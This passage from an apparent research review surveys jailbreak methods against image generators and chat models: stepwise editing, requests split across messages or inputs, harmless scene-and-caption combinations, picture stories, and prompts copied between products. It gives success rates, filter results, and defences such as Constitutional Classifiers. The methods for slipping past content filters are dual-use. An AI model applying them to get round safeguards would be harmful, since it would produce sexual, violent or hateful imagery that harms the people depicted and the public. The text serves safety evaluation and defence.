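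Chin and colleagues also excluded every prompt that worked without rewriting on any of the six protected versions of Stable Diffusion they tested. That left 466 prompts about nudity and 216 about violence. Mustafa and colleagues describe no such step, although unmodified I2P prompts can produce nudity in Stable Diffusion. The stricter definition doesn't establish what a company permits, since the classifier applies its own criteria for harm, but it does measure whether the attacker got the picture they wanted.

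OpenAI's system card for Sora suggests that some of these strategies can produce real violations. Before the December 2024 release, external testers generated more than 15,000 outputs under various versions of the safeguards. They found that medical situations and science fiction or fantasy settings weakened the protection against sexual content until OpenAI added further measures. Metaphors and suggestive wording also helped them avoid some of the checks. The testers were looking for breaches of OpenAI's own policy, so there is less doubt here about what counts as a violation. The card doesn't give a success rate for these settings.

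OpenAI reported results for about 200 prompts that should have led to forbidden nudity or suggestive content. Checks on the request stopped 97.25% of them, and checks on the finished video raised this only to 97.59%. Mustafa and colleagues got past Sora's safeguards in 49% to 74% of attempts. Their 2026 study used only prompts designed to avoid detection, while OpenAI's set mixed prompts from early users, testers and GPT-4, many of which may have been easy to recognise. OpenAI also counted only content that it had already classed as violating.

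Mustafa and colleagues attribute their results to moderation that reacts to surface wording and misses intent. That may be true of some of the systems they tested, but they couldn't inspect how those systems worked, and not every system worked that way by then. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a system card from the same month as their study, describes a reasoning monitor like the one in Images 2.5, but they didn't test Images 2.0.

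## Image requests divided into steps or parts, from Chain-of-Jailbreak to pictures with captions

Many image generators are now part of a chat, so a user can ask for a harmless picture and then change it in small steps into one that the generator would have refused to make if asked directly. This is the image version of gradual escalation. The last step may be only a small edit to an existing picture, whereas in a text chat the model still has to write the forbidden answer at the end.

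A user can also combine harmless parts into something harmful. A photograph of a burnt cake and the words "just like Grandma's" are each harmless, but together they insult her cooking. Hateful memes often work the same way, and a filter that checks the picture and the words separately will miss what they mean together.

### Editing a harmless picture into a forbidden one

*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step* (2024) tested step-by-step editing on the image services of GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Annotators wrote forbidden requests on nine subjects, including violence, hate speech and pornography, and the researchers kept the 120 that all four services refused. A language model then divided each request into a harmless first version and an edit that restored the forbidden content. After checking by hand, the researchers had 776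 sequences, about six per request. They entered these on the companies' websites, and three annotators decided by majority whether each attempt produced a harmful picture.

| Service | Sequences that succeeded | Requests that succeeded (sample of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 60% |

The second column is higher because it apparently counts a request as successful if any of its sequences worked.

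Direct requests have a success rate of 0% in the paper because the researchers had discarded every request that a service accepted. Five simple jailbreak templates are a more useful comparison, and they succeeded on 0% to 14% of the same 50 requests. Each template seems to have had one try per request, so it is fairer to compare them with the first column. Editing still succeeded much more often. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, it succeeded 27.6% of the time, compared with 8% for the best template.

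The success rates may overstate the harm. Only 19.3% of the prompt sets were purely pictorial, and most of the others asked for a written slogan. Anyone can type a slogan onto a blank background, so a service that produces an image of one may break its own rules without giving the user much help. Success rates for edits to the picture itself varied far more between services, from 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 72% on GPT-4o.

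The Chain-of-Jailbreak paper attributes the attack's success to safeguards that focus on the current message instead of the whole conversation, and on the request instead of the picture it will produce. Consistent with this explanation, sequences whose final edit contained nothing sensitive succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 44% and 45% for the other two kinds. The researchers also expanded 50 failed sequences by hand to between three and five steps, and the success rate rose with each added step. But every expansion was also a new attempt at a request that had already failed, so the extra steps may not explain the whole rise.

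The proposed defence, Think Twice Prompting, tells the model to describe the picture it is about to make and decide whether that picture is safe. The researchers tested it on 40 sequences that had succeeded on all four services. Asking only for a description stopped 26% of them on average, asking only for a safety decision stopped 94%, and asking for both stopped 97%.

The researchers had no access to the services' system prompts, so they added the instruction to the user's message, which an attacker would never do. They also didn't test harmless requests, which a model may refuse more often after being told to look for danger.

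### What memory adds

The image generator behind a chat may accept only one description at a time, so the system has to turn the conversation into a single description. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), first released in April, examines the risk this creates. If the input filter checks only the newest message, it does not check the combined description that the generator receives.

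Zhao and colleagues give a simple argument for why dividing a request should work. Suppose a forbidden prompt contains an amount of malice M, and the filter blocks any message that contains more than ω. If the user spreads the malice evenly over N messages, each contains M/N, and

$$\frac{M}{N} < \omega \quad \text{whenever} \quad N > \frac{M}{\omega}.$$

If a prompt's malice were divided evenly across enough messages, every message would pass the filter. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't divide evenly, since one word may carry most of it. Their attack, Inception, uses software to divide a prompt along its grammar, then rewords and divides again any part that the filter blocks. Each message is in ordinary language, but the automated search makes this a borderline case of a prompt-level attack.

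If a request is divided into too few messages, one part remains recognisable and the filter blocks it, but with too many, the system may lose the original meaning when it combines them. In one failed case, a request for a violent scene produced a picture without violence.

Companies' image-generation APIs usually keep no history, so the researchers built a simulated chat system around Stable Diffusion 3.5, with OpenAI's moderation models checking both messages and pictures. GPT-4o judged the results. Inception succeeded on 32.3% of one set of 100 prompts, compared with 12.3% for the best of five other attacks, and on 28.7% of a set of 30, compared with 16.7%. Chain-of-Jailbreak was not among the five. When the researchers had a language model reword each prompt as a whole instead of dividing it, the success rate on the smaller set fell to 16.7%, so dividing the prompt seems to help.

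They also compared three kinds of memory, which pass on the whole conversation, a summary of it, or only the earlier messages that seem most relevant. They conclude that better memory makes a system easier to jailbreak because it captures the user's intent more accurately, but the evidence for this is mixed. When they reused attacks that had worked before, the success rates were lowest against the third kind, which loses the most detail (18.7% and 18.0% on the two sets). However, full memory was more vulnerable than summaries in the first round of attacks and less vulnerable when the attacks were reused.

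The filter tests gave clearer results. On the smaller set, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time when OpenAI's moderation checked only the messages, 30.7% when it checked only the picture, and 28.7% when it checked both. Checking individual messages therefore adds very little protection against a divided request if the system already checks the picture.

When the researchers checked the combined conversation by placing OpenAI's text moderation between the memory and the generator, the success rate fell only from 32.3% to 27.7% on the larger set and from 28.7% to 21.3% on the smaller one. They suggest the parts may describe how a forbidden thing looks without naming it, so even the full description seems acceptable. If so, the attack is a subtle semantic edit spread over several messages.

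Inception also worked on commercial services, with success rates of 48.0% on ChatGPT 5, 52.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.7% on Grok 3. These rates are higher than in the simulation, which is surprising because the researchers prepared the attacks there and didn't adapt them to each service. The commercial generators may be better at drawing what a fragmented conversation describes. The paper gives no success rate for direct requests on these services, so some of the prompts may have worked without being divided.

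### Harmless pictures with harmless words

A single prompt can also combine a scene and a piece of text that are harmless separately but unsafe together. For *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write prompts that each describe a scene and the words to appear in it. They removed any prompt in which the scene or the words were unsafe alone, then kept the strongest tenth of the rest. The final 1,400 prompts cover hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography. GPT-4o judged the pictures from nine generators. The table also gives the share of pictures in which text-recognition software matched part of the requested words.

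| Generator | Unsafe pictures | Words partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| DALL·E 2 | 25.1% | 4.9% |
| GlyphControl | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 38.2% | 16.4% |
| SDXL | 44.4% | 18.5% |
| DeepFloyd | 59.1% | 37.0% |
| Proteus | 62.9% | 31.4% |
| DALL·E 3 | 68.2% | 50.4% |
| OpenDalle | 69.1% | 48.4% |

The two columns rise almost together. Safe Latent Diffusion has built-in, training-free safety guidance, but Liu and colleagues attribute its low rate mainly to its poor spelling. A low score on this test may therefore mean only that a generator can't write text correctly, and the risk should grow as generators improve.

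The table counts only the DALL·E pictures that passed OpenAI's own filter. The filter let through 76.9% of the DALL·E 3 results, so about 52% of all prompts gave the user an unsafe picture.

All these rates are approximate because the judge, GPT-4o, makes errors. On 482 pictures that people had also labelled, it correctly labelled 75.7% of the safe ones and 72.9% of the unsafe ones. If it made errors at those rates on every generator, even one that never produced an unsafe picture would score about 24%. Safe Latent Diffusion scored far less, so the error rates must differ between generators. The collection also defines harm broadly in places, for instance by counting political satire as a kind of hate speech, though many people would defend such satire.

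To test filters on prompts, Liu and colleagues added 5,600 safe prompts, made by removing or replacing one half of each unsafe combination. A filter that let everything through would be right 80% of the time. Lists of forbidden words from two image services scored slightly lower. GPT-3.5 scored 72.8% to 77.3%, depending on the subject, and OpenAI's moderation service reached 80.3% at best. These results are discouraging, but overall accuracy is a poor measure when four fifths of the prompts are safe. A filter that caught half the unsafe prompts and wrongly blocked one safe prompt in eight would also score 80%, yet some companies might find it useful.

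Filters on the finished pictures did only a little better. Q16 had the best result, correctly classifying 65.0% of the hate speech pictures, compared with 59.9% for passing everything. On the other subjects, no filter beat passing everything or blocking everything, whichever was more accurate, by more than about three percentage points. GPT-4o supplied these labels too, so some of the filters' apparent mistakes may be labeling errors.

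Three online services also let most of these prompts through. Midjourney rejected none of 44 hate speech prompts, Gen-2 rejected 4.5% and Leonardo.AI 11.4%. Between 24% and 40% of the pictures they produced were unsafe.

Newer generators can write much longer passages. *TYPO* (2026) describes an attack on commercial generators in which the harmful content is readable text inside the picture. Because the words are harmful by themselves, a filter that reads them could in principle catch the attack.

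### Picture stories and split editing requests

A chat that keeps characters consistent from one image to the next can also produce a comic. In a Nazi children's book from 1936, one picture shows a prosperous couple with a thin Jewish lawyer, and a later one shows the couple poor and the lawyer fat and rich. The sequence is antisemitic propaganda, even though each picture is fairly ordinary on its own.

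Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, use this example to introduce a test of five Gemini and GPT image models. They adapted 55 stories from posts on the forum 4chan into sequences of two to five ordinary-looking pictures, in two languages and three drawing styles, and ran each version three times on every model. Of the 4,950 attempts, 4,717 produced a full set of pictures. Human annotators found that the hateful story came across in more than 80% of each model's completed sets, and in 99.0% of GPT Image 2's. Newer models tended to produce such sets more often than their predecessors, probably because they are better at following instructions and keeping characters consistent.

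Among existing safety classifiers, Q16 detected 34.9% of these stories and Llama Guard 4 detected 1.4%, while the best general-purpose model detected 67.5%. A monitor that examined all the prompts in a session together detected 97.3% and wrongly flagged 1.82% of harmless stories. That low false-alarm rate is more impressive because the harmless stories were lightly edited versions of the hateful ones.

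This is a far better result than Zhao and colleagues got from checking the combined conversation. Their check used a general moderation model, while Leng and colleagues built theirs to detect hateful stories. Inception also reworded whatever a filter blocked, whereas the stories used fixed prompts. A user could avoid a session monitor by requesting each panel in a separate chat, though that would make it harder to keep the characters consistent.

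A request can also be divided between the inputs of an image editor that accepts more than one. In *When the Editing Intent Is Split*, Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026) used text to say which part of a photograph to edit and a second picture to convey the change, so that neither gave the full request. They tried 766 such requests on seven editors. GPT Image 2 accepted 68.28% and Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro accepted 91.38%, but their rates of successful, highly harmful edits were almost identical, at 62.14% and 62.01%, because more of Qwen's edits failed or did little harm.

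GPT Image 2 accepted about 2% of requests in one risk category and 100% in another, so its average acceptance rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. Ye and colleagues propose reconstructing the complete edit from all the inputs before judging it, and report that this catches substantially more of the attacks.

Two other attacks go beyond the written prompt. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) places the instructions entirely inside an uploaded picture. *OrchJail* (2026) uses an automated search to make image agents combine harmless-looking tool steps into a harmful picture.

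### Undressing photographs with and without a jailbreak

Much of the real misuse of image editors involves sexual pictures of people who haven't agreed to them, and some of it needs no jailbreak. In June 2026 the technology watchdog AI Forensics looked at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and small web apps called Spaces. Its researchers plainly asked the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven of the top nine did so (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026).

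The researchers didn't disguise their requests and didn't need to. Only 3% of the Spaces they audited showed any sign of checking the output, although Hugging Face's rules forbid such pictures. They also monitored other people's requests to these tools and found that 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone, or about three fifths of all requests. They report that 95% targeted women and 6.7% targeted a minor.

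Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service. In a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), the company was asked what, if anything, it was doing to prevent the exploitation of women and children.

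In early 2026, users made sexualised pictures of real people with Grok, which seems closer to this case than to a jailbreak. xAI responded by adding a restriction, which suggests that many users hadn't needed to get around an existing one.

Reports from December 2025 that people had used Gemini and ChatGPT to remove clothing from photographs are harder to classify. Both products had safeguards, so a user must either have got past them or have asked for something they allowed. Changing someone's ordinary clothes to swimwear, for example, can humiliate them without being explicit enough for a nudity filter to block. To tell which happened in a given case, one would need to know the exact requests and the rules in force at the time.

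Sometimes the app is disguised instead of the request. *A hidden network of nudifying tools was found lurking* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes an investigation that found hundreds of apps posing as harmless tools, such as pet photo editors and language tutors, while secretly running explicit image generators. A generator built for explicit pictures wouldn't refuse to make them, so the disguise presumably helps the apps get past app store checks.

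A service that already refuses direct requests needs checks that consider messages, words and pictures together. For a tool with no safeguards, even a basic check of its output would help. The platform that hosts such tools can also test them. In August 2026 AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce sexual pictures of people without their consent, a use of AI that the EU has since banned.

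## How far a strategy carries from one system to another

People use the word "transfer" for three different things. Someone may paste a prompt that worked on ChatGPT into Grok. They may write a new prompt for Grok that uses the same technique. Or they may try a technique devised for chat models, such as gradual escalation, on an image generator.

A company that learns of a jailbreak in a competitor's product needs to know whether the wording or the technique carries over to its own. If only the exact wording does, the company can block it. If the technique carries over but the wording doesn't, a list of known prompts will be nearly useless, and the company has to test its product against new examples of the technique.

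In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked for a range of harmful requests in every system it tested, according to a BBC report from June 2026. This doesn't show that the jailbreaks transfer, because the institute may have needed a different one for each system.

### One request in ChatGPT and Grok

In a widely reported case, Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI systems, found a single request that worked on two products. In early May 2026 its researchers found that the request, which looked harmless and named none of these subjects, made ChatGPT produce pictures of graphic injuries, apparent sexual violence and nudity. The people in the pictures were invented adults.

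Mindgard told OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the request, but they easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI in June, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers replied that slightly changed prompts still produced such pictures.

Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published on 14 July, reports that the request also worked on Grok on 11 June. The researchers reported this to Grok's developer the next day and again got an automated reply. They write that the request and variations of it work on several other models, which they don't name. A follow-up check found that ChatGPT still had the problem.

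The evidence is weaker for Grok than for ChatGPT. The BBC saw some of ChatGPT's pictures, and OpenAI responded by adding safeguards. For Grok, the evidence is a video that Mindgard shared with reporters, which Axios describes in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. When Axios tried the request itself, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed but gives no success rate for either product, so the case shows that one request can work on both, but not how often. Mindgard also has a commercial interest in showing that safeguards fail.

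ChatGPT's pictures looked like real crime-scene photographs, whereas Grok's looked more like horror films or magazine nudes. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that the models' training material might explain the difference. Grok's terms of service warn users that some input can lead to sexual or violent output, so the same request could be a clear jailbreak on ChatGPT but produce something closer to permitted content on Grok.

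OpenAI's attempted fixes also test transfer, because a product with a new safeguard is in effect a new target. Mindgard infers that OpenAI added a simple classifier to recognise the request without changing the model's underlying tendency. This is a guess, since outsiders can't see the safeguard, but it would explain why small changes got past it.

Something similar had happened a few months earlier. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way to make ChatGPT produce sexualised pictures of invented and real people. The researchers found it on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but in June the researchers showed the BBC a new picture they had made by another method.

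### Copied prompts and the rate for plain requests

Results from larger tests of copied prompts vary widely. *TYPO* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, July 2026) used an automated attack to make four commercial image generators write harmful text inside pictures. It then tested the prompts found for each generator, unchanged, on the other three. The prompts succeeded on 91% to 96% of requests with their original targets and on 57% to 83% with the others.

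Some of those requests would have worked without any attack. Let b be the success rate of plain requests on the new system and a the rate of the copied prompts. There are two simple ways to measure what the prompts added:

$$g = a - b, \qquad h = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}.$$

g is the increase in percentage points, and h is the increase as a share of the requests that failed when asked plainly. The table lists both for the published rates.

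| New target | Plain requests (b) | Copied prompts (a) | Increase (g) | Share of failed requests (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0% | 57–68% | 57–68 points | 57–68% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 12% | 72–81% | 60–69 points | 68–78% |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 10% | 73–81% | 63–71 points | 70–79% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 29% | 74–83% | 45–54 points | 63–76% |

Seedream has the highest single rate for copied prompts but the smallest increase, because nearly a third of the requests worked without a disguise. The last column corrects for this, but it assumes that a disguise never causes a request to fail when the plain version would have worked. Panda and Rai's tests of tone showed that this can happen. By either measure, most of the attack's effect carried over. GPT-Image-2 was the hardest target for copied prompts, whichever generator they came from.

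Ignoring how often plain requests succeed can reverse the conclusion about which model is more vulnerable to an attack. The July study also tested SneakyPrompt, an older automated attack, on two collections of requests. With Seedream, SneakyPrompt succeeded on 34% and 29%, while plain requests succeeded on 29% and 34%, so the attack added nothing on average. With GPT-Image-2, SneakyPrompt succeeded on only 13% and 15%, but plain requests never succeeded, so all of its successes were gains. Comparing only SneakyPrompt's scores would make Seedream look about twice as vulnerable.

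Copied prompts did far worse in *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), which tested 2,048 prompts on newer commercial systems. Another team had optimised the prompts against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with simple filters. An automated judge counted 0.8% as successes on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2.

Several differences could explain the gap. Xie and colleagues copied prompts from one current commercial system to another, whereas these prompts came from an old open model. The content also differed, and a filter trained on forbidden scenes may overlook writing in an ordinary-looking picture.

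Kharlapenko and colleagues also isolated the filter's effect by keeping the generator and the moderation model the same and changing only how strict the moderation was about sexual content. Two language models trained to write attacks against the lenient setting succeeded with 13.0% and 8.3% of pictures at that setting, and with none at the strict one. Those prompts came from trained attackers, but prompts written by hand would face the same filter. A prompt may therefore fail to transfer even between two products that use the same generator. OpenAI's image models, for example, come with two moderation levels, so the model's name doesn't fully identify what a researcher tested.

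### One technique on several products

Techniques carry over between chat models more reliably than exact prompts do, but their success rates vary widely. The novelist's request had success rates from 0% to 100% on seven models, and requests rewritten as poems had rates from under 1% to over 75%. Saying that a family transfers is therefore of little use without saying how often it works on the new model.

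*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the same variation in money. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four leading chat models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no general-purpose jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. Unlike a success rate for a fixed number of tries, cost reflects a determined attacker's ability to keep adapting a technique, but it doesn't show which techniques carried over from one model to another.

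Results for the five image strategies that Mustafa and colleagues tested in 2026 varied much less between systems. Perhaps the systems have similar weaknesses, but judging every picture by the same standard also hid differences in what each company forbids.

Those differences can be very large even without a jailbreak. Reuters sent Grok a batch of 43 prompts for sexualised images, and Grok produced them in 29 cases. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts. Grok had produced such images more often in an earlier batch, and Reuters couldn't tell whether the drop was due to a change in the model, a change in policy or chance.

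The way researchers count successes can also make a technique appear to carry over when it doesn't. Perception-Guided Jailbreak reported high success rates on DALL·E 3, but it counted any prompt that got past the filter as a success. Kharlapenko and colleagues reproduced its results on open models to within a few points, but on DALL·E 3 they got no images that people confirmed as violations. OpenAI may also have strengthened its filters since the original test.

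A company's next model is also a new target, and it isn't always harder to jailbreak. In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, repeated the Brennan Center for Justice's spring tests of six image generators and found that only one company had made real improvements. OpenAI's own tests show lower failure rates for its newer models, but the failures are too few to establish an improvement. It reports that forbidden sexual pictures got past the checks for 2.07% of test prompts with Images 2.0, and for 0.52% and 1.04% with the two 2.5 models. These percentages fit a set of only 193 prompts, which would mean four pictures with the old model and one or two with the new ones.

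In autumn 2026, Kharlapenko and colleagues reported that Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2 were easier to mislead than the older DALL·E 3 into showing graphic violence (about 21% and 19% of prompts, against 5%) and self-harm (47% and 11%, against 1%). However, a different model had written the prompts for DALL·E 3. For nudity, DALL·E 3 had the highest confirmed success rate, at 13.3%, compared with 9.5% for Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. The news report *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) says that newer models may be even easier to trick into producing forbidden nude pictures, which doesn't match those figures.

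### Does an image generator have a persona to manipulate?

In 2025, Mustafa and colleagues argued that attacks on chat models and image generators share principles but differ in execution. The same year, Zhao and colleagues gave two reasons why attacks that work through conversation should mostly fail on image generators.

One difference is that an image generator, unlike a chat model, has no assistant persona to abandon, so it may respond to a story about a lawless AI by drawing a robot.

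The other reason is that an image generator typically draws the story along with the request. A chat model can treat a long story as background and answer the question at the end. Image generators typically use cross-attention, which lets every word of the prompt influence every part of the picture. If the user adds a school, a teacher and a lesson to make a request seem innocent, the generator will draw them too, and the forbidden subject may become small, vague or absent.

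This is convincing for a generator that works alone, such as Stable Diffusion. Even there, extra detail can help the attacker. Rando and colleagues found that unrelated objects could hide a nude figure from the picture filter. The attacker needs enough detail to get past the filter but not so much that the subject disappears.

The persona argument is weaker when a language model checks the prompt. A stated purpose, such as teaching, can influence that check even if it has no effect on the generator. So a pretext that works on an image service may have worked by influencing a language model, as it does in a chat.

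Newer generators also make the division less clear. Google built Nano Banana Pro on its Gemini 3 Pro model, and such systems can compose whole passages of text. In a pilot test, Xie and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Image 400 harmful requests, asking once for written text and once for a picture containing it. On average, the model's compliance rate was 43.8 percentage points higher for pictures. They counted compliance without scoring how harmful the results were, so the gap in real harm could be smaller. Still, the test suggests that refusals trained for text don't fully carry over to pictures, even within one model.

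### Chat methods on seven image generators

In April 2026, Ying, Dai and colleagues tested borrowed methods directly in *Reading Between the Pixels*. They tried to make image generators write harmful text inside otherwise ordinary pictures, and required the generator to compose the text itself instead of copying it from the prompt. GPT-4o judged the pictures and agreed with people on 92.5% of a sample.

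The three methods tested come from research on chat models. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside another task, JailBroken uses attacks from Wei and colleagues' 2023 paper, and MultiLingual translates the request. The table shows the rate for plain requests and the lowest and highest rates among the three methods, for one set of 50 requests and another of 100.

| Generator | Plain, 50 requests | Borrowed, 50 requests | Plain, 100 requests | Borrowed, 100 requests |
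|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 26% | 24–28% | 19% | 26–29% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 24% | 24–30% | 21% | 25–31% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 30% | 30–36% | 24% | 29–33% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26% | 28–38% | 21% | 28–38% |
| Qwen-Image | 32% | 36–42% | 25% | 35–39% |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 34% | 32–40% | 27% | 31–37% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 34% | 34–42% | 28% | 36–44% |

The borrowed methods rarely helped much, beating plain requests by more than ten percentage points in only seven of the 42 comparisons. With GPT Image 1.5 and the smaller set, the best of them worked for 15 requests, compared with 12 when the requests were made plainly, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger set gives somewhat better evidence of transfer, because all three methods beat plain requests on every generator there, by up to 17 points with Nano Banana Pro.

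Two methods designed for image generators, SneakyPrompt and DACA, did no better, adding three or four points on average. None of these older methods suited this task, so the poor results aren't evidence that chat methods are especially unsuited to images.

Ying and colleagues also built an attack in which a language model writes a three-part prompt. One part gives the request an innocent setting, often fictional or educational. Another describes a scene where writing would look natural, and the last concerns the text itself. The attack's success rate averaged 65.57%. With Nano Banana Pro and the larger set of requests, it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 21% for plain requests. Its success rate fell to 28% without the innocent setting and to 22% without the part about the text.

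These results suggest that a fictional or educational pretext can carry over to image generators if the rest of the prompt suits the new medium. The attack was automated and could revise each prompt twice, but most of its success didn't depend on revisions. Without them, it still had a 52% success rate with Nano Banana Pro.

The study covers only text drawn inside pictures, so it provides very little evidence about nudity or violence. Its requests came from collections written for chat models, and the harm lay in what the text said, which probably favoured methods borrowed from chat. But illegible answers counted as failures, and Ying and colleagues think distorted writing made the borrowed methods less successful. If so, some of the low success rates reflect bad lettering rather than refusals. None of the three methods used a conversation, so the study doesn't settle most of the persona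 argument.

Three months later, Xie and colleagues also tried to get text in pictures and had much higher success rates with other chat jailbreaks. Four programs that revise their prompts after each failure averaged 32% to 81% on one set of requests, compared with 13% for plain requests. On GPT-Image-2, the best of the four reached 83%, while no plain request worked.

The programs needed 13 to 38 rounds of revision on average. They adapted each prompt to the generator being tested, so the method of searching for prompts carried over, rather than any particular wording or family of jailbreak. The many attempts may also have inflated the success rates.

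The results of the two studies can't simply be combined, because even plain requests from the same collection succeeded at different rates on Nano Banana Pro, 26% in the April study and 12% in the July study. The April judge marked each attempt as a success or a failure, while the July study counted an attempt as a success only if its judge gave it at least four points out of five. Google may also have changed the service in between.

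### When a chat model writes the image prompt

Most people reach an image generator through a chat. Zhao and colleagues describe the process with a formula. If Q is the user's series of messages and I is the finished picture, then

$$I = F_{\text{out}}\bigl(M(\text{Mem}(F_{\text{in}}(Q)))\bigr).$$

An input filter checks the messages, a memory component turns the conversation into one description, the generator M draws it, and an output filter checks the picture. In the version that Zhao and colleagues attribute to DALL·E 3, a language model summarises the conversation and sends the summary to the generator. The formula leaves out the step where the chat model can refuse to pass anything on.

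This arrangement weakens both of their arguments against borrowed chat methods. The chat model does have a persona and can play a part, so a story can influence it. The story also doesn't have to blur the picture, because the chat model can leave it out and send the generator a short, clear description. But the chat model may also drop details that the user wanted, so the result may still miss the forbidden subject.

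With this set-up, a user can attack both models in one conversation. They can try to persuade the chat model, for instance by escalating gradually, or choose words that the chat model passes on and the image filters misclassify. The chat model also adds a safeguard, because it can refuse or write a milder description than the user asked for.

The chat model can also write a description that is more harmful than the user's request. In the Mindgard case, the request named nothing forbidden, so either the chat model put the violent and sexual content into the description or the image model added it. Outsiders can't tell which. ChatGPT titled one picture "Grim crime scene aftermath", which suggests that some part of the system had described the content accurately. A filter that checked only the user's words would have found nothing, but a check of the description or the picture could have caught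 the content.

Researchers can easily miss this because they often test generators without a conversation, through an API, the interface that companies offer to programmers. Ying and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both tested this way, so the 0% for plain requests on GPT-Image-2 is a result for the API. In ChatGPT, where a chat model may rewrite the request first, the rate could be higher.

### The five families compared

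The table separates transfer between products of the same kind from transfer between chat models and image generators. The ratings describe how good the evidence is, not how often the attacks succeed.

| Family | Form in text | Form in images | Evidence for transfer between products | Evidence for transfer from chat to images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional impersonation | A story, an assigned character or a claimed profession | An innocent purpose given for the picture, or a story told to the chat model that writes the prompt | Strong for chat models, with rates from 0% to 100% | Weak: small gains from borrowed methods and larger ones after adaptation, both only for text in pictures |
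| Multi-turn escalation | Requests that become more harmful step by step | Small edits to a harmless picture, or a description spread over several messages | Strong for chat models, moderate for image services | Moderate: it worked on several commercial services, but without a fair comparison with fresh attempts |
| Implication chaining | Sentences or questions that are harmful only together | A harmless scene with harmless words, or a series of ordinary pictures | Moderate for both | Moderate: the structure is the same, but the studies tested each medium separately |
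| Lexical camouflage | Euphemism, changes of tense or tone, verse, translation or encoding | A reworded or translated description | Strong for chat models, with very uneven rates | Weak: translation added about one point on one set of requests and six on another, only for text in pictures |
| Subtle semantic edits | No close equivalent, though a change of tense can alter a request slightly | A different scene that looks much like the forbidden one | Moderate: similar rates on four commercial systems, but no rate for plain requests | None: the examples come from image generators |

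## Which safeguards catch which family, and at what cost

Safeguards differ in what they examine. Li and colleagues distinguish single turns, whole sessions and linked sessions, but a safeguard can also check the finished reply or picture. Checking the output helps because a user who disguises a request usually still wants a recognisable result. For each family, the table lists the narrowest scope that could be enough to catch it and a relevant test result.

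| Family | Narrowest view that could be enough | A test result |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional impersonation | One message and its reply | Franco's persuasive rewrites succeeded on 7.63% of requests with Claude Fable 5.1, without separate filters |
| Multi-turn escalation | The last reply if it is harmful by itself, otherwise the whole conversation | Google's output filter caught two Crescendo replies that the model's refusal training had let through |
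| Implication chaining | One reply for a harmful item among harmless ones, linked chats for a divided goal | Brown and colleagues' detector improved from an AUC of 0.71 to 0.86 when it judged a user's suspicious messages together |
| Lexical camouflage | One message and its reply | Neutral restatement cut the success rate of Panda and Rai's rewrites from 36.1% to 11.0% |
| Subtle semantic edits | The finished picture | Mustafa and colleagues counted 49% to 74% of attempts as successful on four commercial systems |

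These tests used different systems and measures, so the table can't rank the safeguards.

### Filters trained from a written list of rules

The best-documented filters on messages and replies are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. The "constitution" lists in ordinary language what the filters should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with obtaining restricted chemicals.

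A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents more attacks, some spread over several turns. Anthropic trains one classifier on the requests and another on the answers, and adds a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list of categories and generate new examples.

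This is a way of repairing mismatched generalisation outside the chat model, because the filters see the same forbidden request in many disguises.

The second classifier scores a reply while the model is still writing it. After each token (a short piece of text), it estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. By the later part of training, the estimate is the highest score so far:

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau).$$

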